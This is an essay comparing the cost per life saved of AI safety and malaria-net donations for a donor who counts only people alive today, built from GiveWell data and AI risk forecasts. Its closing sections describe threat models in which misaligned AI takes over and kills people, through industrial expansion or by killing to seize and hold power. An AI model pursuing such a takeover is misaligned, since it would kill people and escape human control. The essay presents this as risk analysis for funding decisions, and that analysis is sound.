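# AI safety versus global health spending when only people alive today count

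## The comparison and the terms it uses

Donors who want to save lives can fund health programmes whose effects researchers have measured, such as distributing insecticide-treated nets where malaria is common. They can also fund AI safety, which means technical research into making advanced artificial intelligence do what people intend, and policy work on how companies and governments develop it. Supporters of this work fear that AI could otherwise kill enormous numbers of people, perhaps everyone. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, have long disagreed about how these two uses of money compare. Much of the disagreement is about how much future generations should count.

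Suppose a donor has $1 million to give to either malaria prevention or AI safety, and gives no weight to anyone not yet born. A child protected by a bed net counts in full, and so does every living person whom AI safety work keeps alive. The births that human survival would make possible don't count. The question is which gift this donor should expect to save more lives.

In this comparison, an AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills most or all living people. The term excludes futures in which people survive but lose control of their affairs to AI systems. Those futures may also be dreadful, but a count of deaths does not capture what is bad about them.

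### What is left when future generations drop out

The usual case for reducing the risk of human extinction rests on the number of people who might live later. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that advanced technology could sustain a very large population across the reachable universe, and that standard utilitarians should therefore maximise the probability that humanity gets there. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses several estimates of the future population. The most cautious, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, is 100 trillion people. On that estimate, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. If only the 8 billion or so people alive now count, the same reduction is worth as much as saving 80 lives.

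The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes a donor in much the same position. The donor can give $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, and expect to give one child 70 more years of life, or give it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means 100 quadrillion good future lives, the expected gain from the nuclear gift is ten lives, or 700 years, which is ten times the gain from the nets. Thornley stipulates these figures for a philosophical argument, and they are not estimates of what either charity achieves. If we keep his figures but count only the 8 billion people alive today, the nuclear gift is expected to save less than a millionth of one life.

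Thornley thinks the most natural reply is that the malaria gift helps someone who exists, while nearly all the gain from the other gift goes to people who might never exist. Philosophers call such positions person-affecting views. Many of these views start from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some particular person. Thornley later argues against them, but one can work out what follows from the donor's premise without accepting it.

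The premise also changes how disasters compare. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, the 99% war already involves almost all of the loss, and extinction adds about 80 million deaths. Parfit held that if all generations count equally, the difference between the 99% war and extinction is the greater loss, because extinction prevents every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, call this the long-run argument. A longtermist, who gives great weight to the far future, therefore cares a great deal whether a catastrophe leaves survivors. For a near-termist, who gives priority to people living now or soon, sparing one person in a hundred makes the catastrophe about one per cent less bad.

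Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), pointed out that even if future children didn't matter, extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, the whole population at the time. The population in July 2026 was 8.3 billion, according to the UN projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). So the donor cannot dismiss AI safety on principle. The comparison with global health then depends on how likely those deaths are and how much spending can reduce that risk.

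### From a risk to a price per life

The basic formula is short:

**cost per life saved = money spent ÷ (living people at stake × fall in the probability that they die)**

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that a $1 billion research programme "cuts the risk by 0.01%". What is the cost per expected life saved?

Which gift saves more lives depends on what the 0.01% is a percentage of. If it is a relative reduction, the programme removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, which falls from 10% to 9.999%. The probability of death then falls by 0.00001, and the programme saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If it is a reduction in percentage points, the risk falls from 10% to 9.99%, and the programme saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. If the donor's $1 million buys a thousandth of the programme's effect,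 it saves 80 lives on the first reading and 800 on the second. Spent on nets at Thornley's $4,500 a life, it would save about 220, which is more than the programme would save on the first reading but fewer than on the second.

The two readings differ by a factor of one divided by the risk, so confusing them causes the largest error when the risk is small. Lewis assumes a project that lowers a 1% risk of extinction this century by a proportional 1%, from 1% to 0.99%. A reader who took that for a whole percentage point would conclude that the project eliminates the risk. The project also costs $1 billion in each year of the century, so the full reduction costs $100 billion. Dividing a single year's spending by the century's fall in risk gives a price a hundred times too low.

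The 80 lives in the invented example are an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The $1 million has about a one in 100 million chance of saving 8 billion people from an AI catastrophe, and otherwise it saves nobody. The figure for nets is also an average, but it covers many thousands of nets, so the real result should be close to it. A donor who cares only about expected value ignores this difference. Greaves and MacAskill mostly reason this way, but they concede that their argument may need a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

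Giving the donor a thousandth of the programme's effect also assumed that every million buys the same amount of safety. The donor needs to know the effect of the marginal dollar, the next one anybody gives. Greaves and MacAskill think a proportional share is roughly right for an individual, but they expect diminishing returns, since sensible funders take the best opportunities first. A donor who gives after the first billion would then buy less safety per dollar than the average. For health programmes, they follow GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar, in assuming that benefits rise in proportion to spending even at very large sums.

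Counting lives also ignores how many years each person loses, which is why many analysts prefer to count life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person. A young child saved by a net has most of a lifetime ahead, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. Lewis subtracts the world's mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 and gets 32.5 lost years per person. That is probably too low, because people who have already reached 38 will on average live past 70.5. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounds a similar subtraction to 40. If a child gains 70 years and the average person 40, switching from lives to life-years nearly halves the relative value of AI safety. On the less favourable reading of the invented example, the donor's million would buy 3,200 life-years through AI safety and about 15,500 through nets.

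That arithmetic assumes lives of ordinary length. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it at once, rather than never, then lengthens the expected lives of existing people whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. A child whom a net saves today could also live those extra centuries, which limits how far they separate the donor's two options. If anything, they remove the child's advantage in years and bring the comparison back towards a plain count of lives. They do matter for the choice of work within AI safety. On Bostrom's premises, research that makes AI less dangerous is a gain, but work that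 only delays it loses present lives, because about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

### Who counts as present

"Only present lives count" can mean several things. On the strictest version, which philosophers call presentism, only people alive today matter. Necessitarianism includes everyone who will exist whatever we choose, even some people not yet born. A third version includes everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, on the grounds that killing people is a harm no matter when they were born, even if preventing births is not.

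Who counts under necessitarianism depends on what makes someone the same person. Carl Shulman, in *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019), notes that almost any action will soon change the genetic makeup of future births, since a small change in when two people conceive produces a different child. On a strict test of identity, then, hardly anyone born more than a few years from now will exist "whatever we choose", and the group shrinks to roughly the people alive today. (Shulman's own point is that radical life extension could give even this group an enormous stake in the distant future.) Lewis has a looser test in mind, on which someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms the people it kills. Thornley calls the two approaches "narrow" and "wide". Wide views match people in one possible future with counterparts in another, even when they are different individuals.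 Narrow necessitarianism is therefore close to presentism, while the wide version is close to counting everyone alive at the time.

How much it matters that only people alive today count depends on when the disaster happens. Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, and the world's population grew by 69 million in the year to October 2025, according to UN data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). Together, these figures imply roughly 130 million births a year.

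- **In 5 years** the versions nearly agree, because at most some 650 million of the 8.6 billion people then alive will be too young to appear in today's count.
- **In 30 years** they are well apart, because around a quarter of today's people will have died, leaving a little over 6 billion of them in a world of nearly 10 billion.
- **In 100 years** they have almost nothing in common, because hardly anyone alive today will still be living, while everyone alive at the time may number about 10 billion, if the population stays near the 10.2 billion that the UN (2024) projects for the end of this century.

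The donor with $1 million takes the strictest version, called "present lives only" from here on. As Lewis observes, the same reduction in risk is worth less to a donor who holds this view if it comes ten years from now, because some of the people it would have protected will have died and people born in the meantime do not count. The survivors will also be older, with fewer years to lose. Multiplying a 10% risk by 8 billion therefore overstates the expected deaths that count if the risk is spread over the century, but it is nearly right if most of the risk falls within the next decade.

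### Serious, underfunded, or the best buy

People who argue about AI and charity often treat three questions as one: whether AI risk is serious, whether society should spend more on reducing it, and whether reducing it is the best use of a donor's next dollar.

How serious the risk from AI is depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths is serious even if nobody knows how to lower it. Whether society should spend more on AI safety depends on what the extra spending would achieve and what governments would otherwise do with the money. In rich countries, they often spend a lot to prevent a few deaths among their own citizens. A donation to AI safety faces a harder test because the donor could give anywhere in the world, so it has to save lives for less money than the cheapest reliable method found so far.

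A person can consistently answer yes to the questions about seriousness and public spending and no to the one about the donor's dollar. Lewis came close to that position in 2018, judging work against extinction to be better value than additional health care in rich countries but worse value than the best global health programmes. Conversely, reducing a risk too small to alarm anybody could still be the best use of a donor's dollar if there were a cheap remedy that nobody had yet funded.

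## What proven health spending buys, and how expected AI progress changes it

The benchmark for the donor with $1 million is what the best health charities need to save one more life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, with their average cost per life saved for grants from 2022 to 2024. Vitamin A supplements cost $3,500 per life saved, seasonal malaria medicine $4,000, cash incentives for childhood vaccination $4,500 and malaria nets $5,500. At the price for nets, the donor would expect to save about 180 people. If each is a child who lives another 60 years, a more cautious assumption than Thornley's 70, a life-year costs about $90.

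### From a $6 net to a life saved

A net costs only about $6 to deliver. A life costs nearly a thousand times as much, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* sets out the calculation for a $96 million grant from December 2024, which pays for about 35 million nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Nigeria and Zambia. In Nigeria, $1 million works out like this:

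| Step | GiveWell's figure | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 extra children protected |
| Length of effective protection | 1.2 years | about 46,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | about 310 deaths without the nets |
| Fall in those deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths prevented |

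Reaching a child costs more than a net does, partly because households don't use every net and adults sleep under many of them. The death rate combines two international datasets with local surveys, and includes deaths to which malaria contributes indirectly, such as those of children it leaves too weak to survive another illness. GiveWell thinks nets cut malaria deaths among young children by 68% under full, effective coverage, and it uses a figure of 55% for Nigeria.

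This comes to $5,875 for each young child saved. GiveWell then counts older children and adults, who make up about 10,000 of the 27,000 people it expects the whole grant to save. After also adjusting for side benefits, the charity's reliability and money that other funders would have spent on the same nets, it estimates about $4,300 per life saved.

Allowing for other funders' responses can substantially reduce the estimate of how many lives a donation saves. GiveWell (2024) gives an example in which $3,000 buys 2,189 monthly courses of preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria, enough to protect 498 children for a full high-transmission season. Without the medicine, 4.1 children in the area would die of malaria in a year, 2.9 of them during that season. The medicine prevents 46% of the seasonal deaths, or 1.3. GiveWell credits the donor with saving one life, because it expects some other funders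 to respond by moving money to different programmes.

GiveWell's largest grant so far has a similar cost per death prevented. In May 2026 it approved $276 million for nets in the DRC between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million extra ones because the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some nets itself. The Global Fund will now spend that money on delivery.

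### What the next dollar buys

These averages describe money that GiveWell has already committed. Saving the next life usually costs more. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell (2021), the Against Malaria Foundation spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and its next $2 million where there is less malaria, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but donors who give after the first $1 million pay $8,000 per life saved. Real grants differ by as much. In March 2024, GiveWell funded seasonal malaria medicine at around $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo.

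GiveWell compares programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes by using as a benchmark the good that a dollar does as cash for someone living on $2.15 a day. Doubling such a person's consumption for a year counts as one unit of value, and a dollar of cash buys about 0.003 units. Preventing the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. Preventing the deaths of the 170 young children in the Nigerian example is therefore worth about 19,700 units, more than six times what $1 million in cash would achieve. Including deaths prevented among older people, protected children's higher adult earnings, and the adjustments brings the grant to 15 times the benchmark.

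In 2025, GiveWell (2026) generally considered only grants rated at 8 times the benchmark or more, and the money it granted averaged about 16 times. It has since lowered the threshold to 6 times because it expects to have more money to give. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the change may allow about $90 million in additional grants this year.

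GiveWell's funding threshold matters more to the donor than the average does. GiveWell expects to fund everything it finds above the threshold, so in principle an extra dollar goes to something close to it. A net campaign with the same mix of benefits as the Nigerian one, but rated at 6 times the benchmark instead of 15, would cost about $10,800 per life saved, so the donor's $1 million would save about 93 people. This estimate is pessimistic, because GiveWell also expects to keep finding more good openings than it can pay for, and most of what it funds is well above the threshold. Still, comparing AI safety with the $5,500 average probably understates what it costs to save a life through additional health spending.

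A donor who gives to the charity with the lowest average cost may in effect pay for a different programme. If GiveWell was going to fill that charity's budget anyway, it will move its own money to the next programme on its list.

#### What the aid cuts changed

In early 2025 the United States froze foreign aid payments, ordered work to stop and ended many projects. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) counts 25 grants, worth $53 million, for urgent needs created by the cuts, with about two-thirds of the money going to malaria programs. GiveWell had spent around $50 million more on such grants by mid-2026.

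Cuts like these can make a donation do more good. When money is short, health services try to keep treating people who are already sick, and GiveWell warned that prevention, including nets and seasonal medicine, was at high risk of losing funding. GiveWell also looked into paying to deliver nets that other funders had already bought. A donor who pays only for delivery gets the full benefit of a net for part of its cost.

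The cuts also make it less likely that a donation replaces someone else's. In December 2024, when the US President's Malaria Initiative was still a major funder of nets in Nigeria, GiveWell took 15% off its estimate for the country to account for the risk of replacing other funding. With less American money available, that deduction should probably be smaller. But charities that buy nets rely on governments and large funders to distribute them, and a campaign can fail if those partners run out of money.

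#### How much more money could be spent

GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. That is about $670 million to $830 million a year, roughly twice the $347 million it raised in its 2026 financial year. A charity's estimate of its own capacity deserves some caution, but other large channels are opening too. The Global Fund (2026) has started a malaria partnership with GiveWell, beginning with $55 million, and Gavi (2026), the international vaccine alliance, announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for malaria vaccines.

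The cost of saving a life will probably rise as this money arrives. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that the new commitments from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, lower the value of GiveWell's marginal grant, but doesn't expect them to close its funding gap. Coefficient Giving judged in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that the returns to GiveWell's spending fall more slowly than the returns to its own. A donor with $1 million can therefore ignore the gift's effect on the cost of saving a life, while a donor with $1 billion should account for a gradual increase.

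### How wrong the estimates could be

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and says nobody should take them literally. Its cost estimate for Nigeria depends most on the death rate from malaria. GiveWell's best guess for that rate is 0.68% a year, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the true rate is between 0.34% and 1.02%. With everything else unchanged, the cost per life saved is $8,600 at the bottom of that range and $2,900 at the top. Across the equivalent range for the effect of nets, 44% to 66%, the cost only varies from $5,400 to $3,600.

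GiveWell is fairly sure nets work, and much less sure how many children would die without them. For the DRC, GiveWell averages three estimates (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) of the share of children who die before five. It attributes 56% of these deaths to malaria, directly or indirectly, and thinks this share could be off by 30% either way. It uses the same 56% for Sierra Leone, where researchers who took tissue samples from 294 young children after death found that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths.

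GiveWell's best guess is that the DRC grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. When the main uncertainties are combined, GiveWell's estimate has a 50% chance of falling between 5.4 and 20.8 times the benchmark, a 25% chance of being lower and a 25% chance of being higher. If the cost per life saved changes in inverse proportion, it is about $12,200 at the low end of that range and $3,200 at the high end.

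GiveWell has also checked whether past net campaigns in the DRC worked as well as it expected. The campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so children's protection depended on when and where they were born. GiveWell used a national household survey to compare their chances of survival, and found that the campaigns had cut the risk of death by around a quarter, broadly in line with its prediction. The comparison covers deaths from every cause, so it doesn't depend on judging which deaths malaria caused. It isn't a randomised trial, and GiveWell was examining its own grants, but the survey is independent of the charity that supplied the nets.

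It is harder to check what would have happened without the money, because surveys of children can't show what other funders would have done. GiveWell used to think that its grants made net campaigns in the DRC happen sooner, but that the campaigns would have gone ahead eventually without them. It now expects about 16 of the country's 26 provinces to get no campaign in 2027–29 unless it pays. It also worries that other funders may give less once it is the country's largest funder of nets.

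### Children who are not yet born

Some of the children a net protects have not been born when the donor gives. The campaigns under the December 2024 grant were due to start six months to two years after GiveWell approved it, and the nets then protect people for another year or more. If the average death they prevent would have happened two years after the gift, and deaths among young children are spread evenly across the first five years of life, then two in five of the young children saved had not been born on the day of the gift.

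On the donor's strict view, those children don't count, but most of the health programme's benefit remains without them. GiveWell expected the December 2024 grant to save 17,000 children under five and 10,000 older people, nearly all of whom were already alive. Leaving out two-fifths of the young children still leaves about 20,000 of the 27,000. The cost per life saved rises by about a third, from $5,500 to roughly $7,400.

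The loss is larger for the DRC grant, because some of its nets will not be distributed until 2029, and smaller for any programme that spends its money within months. There is no loss for a donor who counts everyone alive at the time of the harm.

### If AI changes everything while the child is still young

All of these prices depend on the assumption that a saved child goes on to live an ordinary life. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could make that assumption false. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) estimates at least a 50% chance that it arrives within one to six years. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to animal protein, bases this estimate on recent forecasts, statements by AI companies and the speed of recent progress. It is one grantmaker's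 judgement, but adequate for a worked example.

To estimate how much of a health donation's value is left, suppose that the 50% consists of a 40% chance that AI soon cures malaria and the other diseases that kill young children, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. The 10% is invented, as in the earlier example. In the remaining 50% of cases, neither happens in the next six years.

It is tempting to write off most of the gift in the case where AI finds a cure, on the grounds that AI would have saved the child anyway. Say that the gift keeps 10% of its value there. If AI kills everyone at some random point in the six years, a child whom the net saved two years from now gets a little over one extra year on average, or about 2% of the expected 60. The value left is then:

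**(0.4 × 10%) + (0.1 × 2%) + (0.5 × 100%) ≈ 54%**

A life that costs $5,500 on ordinary assumptions would cost about $10,100.

But this writes off too much, because it ignores when the child would have died. A net prevents deaths in the year or two after a family hangs it up. A child who would have died of malaria in 2028 gains nothing from a cure in 2031. The gift is redundant only if the cure reaches the child's village before malaria does its damage. If the cure is equally likely to get there at any time in the next six years, and the child would have died two years from now, it comes in time in one case out of three. The gift then keeps two-thirds of its value in the good scenario:

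**(0.4 × 67%) + (0.1 × 2%) + (0.5 × 100%) ≈ 77%**

The price is then about $7,200. Conrad also mentions a range of 25% to 60% for the next five years, so the table shows the price under other forecasts, with the same four-to-one split between cure and catastrophe.

| Chance of transformative AI within six years | Value left if a cure makes 90% of the gift redundant | Value left if the cure must arrive in time | Price of a $5,500 life in the second case |
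|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77% | 88% | $6,200 |
| 50% | 54% | 77% | $7,200 |
| 75% | 31% | 65% | $8,400 |

Even the second method may undervalue the nets. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, according to World Health Organization figures that Reid reports, even though cheap ways to prevent and treat it already exist. Poor roads, staff shortages and lack of money keep those tools from many of the people who need them, and could delay an AI-designed cure as well. If a cure took two years to deliver after it was invented, almost all the deaths that today's nets prevent would otherwise have occurred before it arrived.

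However, AI could still affect the child in the 50% of cases in which nothing happens within six years. A catastrophe 20 years from now would take away about 40 of the child's 60 years. If the same risk is spread over a longer period, each catastrophe removes less of the health programme's benefit, but it still removes some.

The risk of a catastrophe barely reduces the value of bed nets unless the risk is very high. A 10% chance that everyone soon dies lowers their value by about 10%. A donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can still expect nets to save lives at roughly the advertised cost per life. The danger affects the comparison mainly by raising the value of AI safety spending.

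The strict donor has to apply both this discount and the one for children not yet born, which together leave about 58% of the original value. The effective price of saving a life therefore rises from $5,500 to about $9,500, or from the threshold price of $10,800 to nearly $19,000. These prices assume a life of ordinary length. If a good AI future brought the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom imagines, the expected gain per child in the example would be about 400 years instead of 60, and a life-year would cost around $14, though life-years bought through AI safety would become cheaper too.

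### Fast programmes and slow ones

A near-termist who expects transformative AI soon has a reason to prefer help that arrives quickly. Pain relief helps immediately, while better schooling raises a child's earnings over a working life, and much of that gain would come after AI had either made everyone rich or killed them.

Suppose a slow programme delivers its benefits evenly over 20 years, and each year there is an 11% chance, or about 50% over six years, that AI arrives and makes the remaining benefits worthless. The expected benefit falls from 20 years' worth to about 8, so a fast programme that had looked half as good would now look better. If it became clear that AI was only a year away, the same reasoning would favour spending everything at once on the fastest programmes available.

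How much this matters for nets depends on which benefits one counts. Nets prevent deaths soon after the gift, but they raise the earnings of children who avoid malaria only much later, in adulthood. A donor who counts only lives would exclude those earnings, which make up 30% of the benefits in GiveWell's Nigerian estimate. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a review of weaknesses in its own models, puts the share at 20–30% across its top charities. Removing the earnings entirely would lower the Nigerian grant's rating from 15 times the benchmark to about 10.5, still well above the threshold of 6.

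Waiting for a warning and then spending everything is less practical. The nets that GiveWell funded in May 2026 will reach households between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving expected practical limits to keep GiveWell from spending all its money in 2026, and Reid points out that charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums. With one year's notice, a donor could hand out cash or buy medicines that clinics were ready to use. A good net campaign in a new country would take longer to set up, so donors have to fund nets before anyone knows when AI will arrive.

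It is also somewhat odd to become convinced that AI will transform the world within a year or two and then look only for faster ways to do ordinary charity. Conrad had advised grantmakers in other fields to prepare for AI, and a commenter asked why they shouldn't consider moving into AI themselves. Conrad agreed that they should consider it, but replied that most have skills and contacts in their present field and might do worse in a new one. That answer is reasonable for a specialist but weak for a donor, who can fund other people's expertise in either field.

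### Saving lives or raising incomes

A higher chance of a good AI future also strengthens the case for global health programmes that save lives over those that raise incomes. A child who dies this year would miss everything that AI later brings. Cash given to a family this year would improve their lives for only a few years, because the extra money would hardly matter once AI had made everybody much richer.

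GiveWell values preventing a young child's death as much as doubling the consumption of 116 very poor people for one year. If the value of a saved life grew in proportion to its length, an extension from 60 years to 1,400 would raise that number from 116 to about 2,700, while the value of a year of doubled consumption before AI arrives would stay the same.

Proportional growth is a strong assumption, since the thousandth year of a life may be worth less than the tenth. An alternative is to value a life by the logarithm of its total wellbeing, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If every year is equally good, another 1,400 years for a five-year-old is then worth only about 2.2 times as much as another 60. But the logarithm also implies, strangely, that the gain from saving a child is larger the younger the child is, and infinite for a newborn who has not yet had any wellbeing. Neither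 formula gives a reliable number, although both favour saving lives if AI goes well.

The possibility that AI goes badly, however, lowers the value of saving a life relative to giving cash. If everyone dies a few years from now, a child saved today gains only those few years, while a family given cash has already benefited from it. Assuming AI is certain to arrive within six years, saving a five-year-old is more valuable than it would be in a world without AI, unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 96% on the proportional formula or about 57% on the logarithmic one. If AI made people rich but didn't lengthen their lives, any risk of catastrophe would reduce the value of saving a life, but not the value of cash that families spend at once.

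The case for saving lives thus depends heavily on AI extending them, or on the income programme being slow to deliver its benefits. Cash and survival are also more closely linked than this case implies. GiveWell now rates the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, at three to four times its benchmark, after new research raised its earlier estimate. The benchmark leaves out any deaths that cash prevents. A parent who can afford a clinic visit may keep a child alive, and that child has the same chance of a long future as one saved by a bed net.

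## How many people alive today AI could be expected to kill

An invented 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is enough to show how the arithmetic works, but the donor needs a real estimate of how many living people AI might kill. That estimate is a product of four numbers:

**expected life-years lost = chance of the catastrophe × people alive today who are still living when it comes × share it kills × years each had left**

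Without the last number, the formula gives expected deaths. If the catastrophe could come at several times, the donor calculates the product for each time and adds the results. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many of today's people will be alive in a given year and how much longer they would live. The chance of a catastrophe and the share of people it would kill are matters of judgement, and informed people's estimates of the chance differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

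### Estimates of the risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and 80 specialists debated threats to humanity before giving final estimates. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Both groups gave higher figures, 2.1% and 12%, for a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

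Two other well-known estimates from those years cover a wider range of outcomes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. He includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and one question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

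In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of living people within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The panellists gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

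Some of the highest figures come from people who build AI or study how to control it. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science, identified as Evan Hubinger in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his post. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

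| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | About 2120 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
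| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Late 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026, at full speed | AI takeover | Late 2029 | About 50% |

### Why the numbers cannot be swapped

Only some of these events necessarily kill anyone. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep the planet habitable, but he would still count it as a takeover if nobody died.

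The researchers' 5% has the same problem, because the question combined extinction with disempowerment and nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between the two. The term "existential risk", used in much of this literature, is just as broad. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use it to cover futures in which humans survive in a far worse state from which they can't recover. They also point out that a misaligned AI might take power first and cause extinction much later. Most of the people killed long after a takeover would be people who aren't yet born.

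Other public figures have given even vaguer estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given a 20% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both as evidence of the danger from misaligned AI. Neither estimate includes a number of deaths, so the donor can't use them in the formula.

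For a donor who counts only people alive today, a 10% risk by 2030 is very different from a 10% risk by 2100, but the deadline is just as easy to lose. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites the researcher Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction, which came without a date. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate with a deadline a decade away, then restates it a few lines later with a deadline of 2030.

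Some estimates also apply only if no one intervenes to slow AI development. Klainerman mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Christiano's coin-flip estimate likewise supposes that developers go as fast as they can, and he hopes that governments will slow them down. To calculate expected deaths, the donor needs a lower figure that allows for the chance that someone does intervene.

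### From takeover to deaths

To use a takeover estimate, the donor has to know what share of people a takeover would kill. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about 50% of the people now alive on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

Most of those expected deaths come from two causes. The first is industrial expansion. AIs with complete power might expand industry so fast that they make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, for example by boiling the oceans, even if they don't want to hurt anyone. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for humans could be enough to save them. The chance that AIs have such a concern, and that it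 is enough, is estimated in the notes at around 70%. On average, about 30% of people would still die from industrial expansion.

The takeover itself could also be deadly, because killing large numbers of people might help AIs to seize power or keep it. The notes estimate that this kills around 25% of people on average if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. A much smaller part of the total comes from AIs that actively want people dead. Putting the causes together gives a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that some survive, in which case around 35% of people die:

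**(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%**

The weak point is the assumption that AIs would probably care at least a little. One reader replied that the chance of this is no more than 10–15%, since developers who made an AI care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. On that view, a takeover would kill perhaps 90% of people. The notes treat such disagreements as unimportant for most decisions, because people who survived would still have lost control of the future. That is reasonable for a longtermist, but the disagreement matters to the strict donor, who counts deaths and would therefore consider 90% nearly twice as bad as 50%.

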